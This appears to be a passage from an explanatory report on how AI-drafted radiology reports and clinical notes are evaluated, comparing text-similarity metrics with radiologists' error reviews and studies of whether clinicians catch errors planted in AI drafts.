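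Levenshtein distance also tracked the number of errors, about as well as BERTScore. Moramarco and colleagues suggest this is because their human measures, like Levenshtein distance, reflect the work needed to turn a draft into a correct note. Omissions take the most typing, and they correlated more strongly with editing time (0.78) than incorrect statements did (0.60).

Edit distance is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how much work a draft will cause, at least for notes like these. A hospital can't use it to identify dangerous drafts, because restoring a missing "no" adds only three characters, including the space. The general practitioners marked errors that could lead to legal liability as critical, but the main comparison of metrics counts critical and trivial errors together.

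### Do readers catch the errors?

A missing "no" can do harm if the radiologist doesn't restore it, and experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions give reason to doubt that radiologists always will. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

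| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But each suggestion was a single category, not a written report. The review found no study that directly tested whether fluent, confident text makes readers more likely to defer, though it describes this as plausible.

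A draft report's wording may matter less than readers seeing an answer before they have formed their own. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Clinicians' accuracy fell when the advice was wrong, regardless of its label.

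AI-written drafts have caused similar problems outside radiology. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

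*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing this on radiology reports. Three readers reported 20 chest CT scans, starting either from a normal template or from a simulated AI draft. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original radiologists' reports and added one to three errors to half of them. The median reporting time was 573 seconds with the templates and 435 seconds with the drafts. An independent radiologist found about eight significant errors in the 30 reports that began as drafts and about 11 in the 29 that began as templates.

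That result is reassuring but inconclusive, since a few errors either way would reverse it. Half of the drafts also had no planted errors, which makes them far better than the output of current CT systems, most of which did worse than a normal template in Corbière and colleagues' comparison. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, true or false, which would help a reader spot an invented nodule but not one that the draft had left out.

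Omissions are also the main concern in a study from Singapore. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists report 1,054 chest X-rays unaided, then report the same X-rays with a commercial AI tool at least four weeks later. The tool listed possible findings, and the radiologists built each report by accepting or rejecting them. The median time fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for X-rays that the tool classed as normal.

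The radiologists removed at least one of the tool's findings from 46.7% of the reports but added a finding to only 3.1%. The tool may have reported many false findings and missed very few real ones, or the radiologists may have been better at rejecting a finding on the screen than at noticing one the tool had missed, especially in 12 seconds. Sridharan and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so either explanation is possible. Some of the time saved may also have come from the radiologists having seen the X-rays before.

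Drafts can also help radiologists notice abnormalities they would otherwise miss. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a study in which AI-generated preliminary reports cut the reading time for a chest X-ray from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Radiologists' sensitivity to widening of the mediastinum, the central part of the chest, rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. One of the study's authors worked for the system's developer.

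Regulation relies on readers to catch errors in the drafts. According to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), the European Union's AI Act classes diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires both continuing human oversight and monitoring of products in use. The paper also warns that clinicians may become less able to check a system the longer they rely on it. A hospital could test for this by occasionally planting an error in a draft and recording whether the radiologist removes it, with a second check to catch any missed error before the report reaches a patient.

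### RadVLM's scores beside a radiologist's review

*Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (Alzughaibi, 2026) compared text metrics with a radiologist's review of chest X-ray reports drafted by the RadVLM system. RadVLM wrote findings and an impression for 3,000 X-rays from the IU X-ray collection. The findings averaged a RadGraph F1 of 0.251, and the impressions averaged a BERTScore of 0.498.

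The two scores were only weakly correlated (0.18). An impression that scored 0.10 higher on BERTScore came with findings that scored only about 0.03 higher on RadGraph F1. The two metrics scored different sections, and a system can summarise a patient correctly after describing the details badly, so the low correlation is weaker evidence against BERTScore than it seems. But it does mean that readers can't assume the findings are right just because the impression is convincing.

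A radiologist then reviewed 100 of the reports against the images. A report could have several problems.

| Problem | Reports, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Generic or stock phrasing | 41 |
| Missed subtle abnormality | 23 |
| Wrong or missing detail or link between findings | 19 |
| Unnecessary alarm | 12 |
| Spelling, wording or cut-off sentences | 11 |
| Main message not clear in the impression | 9 |
| Wrong side | 6 |
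| Reversed negation or certainty | 5 |

A hospital could not tell from either average score that about one report in 20 reversed a negation or the certainty of a finding. The most common problem, stock phrasing, is mostly harmless, and stock phrases can raise an overlap score. The counts are approximate because they come from one radiologist, and Alzughaibi does not report how the metrics scored the reports with each problem.

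In one published example, RadVLM generated a fluent report with several errors. The radiologist had described a moderate right effusion and a clear left lung. The generated report listed a large right effusion and a small left one, and its impression included an increase in the right effusion, although the model had received only one X-ray and had nothing to compare it with.

A smaller study found the opposite problem, a low score for a correct report. In *Automatic Radiology Report Generation*, Santomauro, Gallesio and colleagues had two radiologists check 47 generated reports against the images and the original reports. Each radiologist found no errors in 29 of the 47. Yet reports with few errors had very different scores on BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, and scores on all three metrics agreed only weakly with the radiologists' error counts.

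### Errors in the human report

A similarity metric can also give a correct draft a lower score because the reference is wrong. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists rated both the original report and one generated by MAIRA-X for each X-ray. They found errors in the sentences of 11.0% of the original reports and 12.3% of the generated ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

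With rates this close, a mismatch is weak evidence against the draft. If the errors occur independently, the original is wrong and the draft right in 0.110 × 0.877, or 9.6%, of cases. The reverse happens in 0.123 × 0.890, or 10.9%. When exactly one of the two reports has such an error, it is therefore the human one about 47% of the time. A text metric would penalise the draft in all of these cases. (The calculation leaves out omissions and includes errors that don't matter clinically.)

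Radiologists often reject each other's reports as well as AI reports. In a large chest X-ray study described in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, readers accepted 73.3% of radiologists' reports and 70.5% of AI reports. They judged that 17.8% of the radiologists' reports and 18.5% of the AI reports missed a finding.

Some of these disagreements have no single right answer. The general practitioners in Moramarco and colleagues' study marked an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions in notes by the consulting doctors. A senior clinician rechecked two of those notes. In one, he confirmed that the doctor had recorded vomiting in the patient's wife and children when only one child had vomited. In the other, he found no mistakes. The statements marked as incorrect were conclusions that the doctor had reasonably drawn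 but the patient had never stated.

### Scoring against the image or an agreed checklist

One way to depend less on the reference is to include the image in the score. Dawidowicz, Hirsch and Tal (2024), in *Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports*, proposed VLScore, which uses a model trained to give an X-ray and its matching report similar embeddings. The image, the candidate and the reference become three points, and the score depends on the area of the triangle between them. With i, g and r for the embeddings of the image, the generated report and the reference:

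T = ½ × √(|i - g|² × |i - r|² - ((i - g) · (i - r))²)

VLScore = 1 - T / 890, or 0 if that is negative

VLScore is high when the triangle is small, and its constant, 890, is roughly the largest triangle area among the ReXVal reports. On ReXVal, VLScore had a Kendall's tau of 0.718 with the radiologists' error counts, compared with 0.515 for RadGraph F1, although counting the candidate's words reaches 0.59 on the same reports. Dawidowicz and colleagues also edited 440 reports by hand and found that VLScore changed more when they removed a diagnosis or changed a location than when they removed phrases with no clinical content.

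The geometry only partly solves the problem of a wrong reference. If the candidate describes the image well, its point lies close to the image's, so the triangle is narrow and the score is high even when the reference is far away. But if the candidate repeats a mistake in the reference word for word, the candidate's and reference's points coincide, so the area is zero and the score is a perfect 1, whatever the image shows. The area is also zero whenever the three points lie on a straight line, even if they are far apart.

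Experts can instead agree on what a text should contain before anyone scores it. *Consultation Checklists* (2022) used a standardised list of facts from the consultation as the reference, in place of one clinician's note. This raised the correlation with human judgment for ROUGE, BERTScore and Levenshtein distance, most of all for BERTScore (20.5%). Clinicians who applied the checklists themselves needed about 45 minutes for two notes. For radiology, a panel would have to draw up each list from the images, so this approach suits a small, carefully checked test set better than the 90,000 drafts a developer may want to score.
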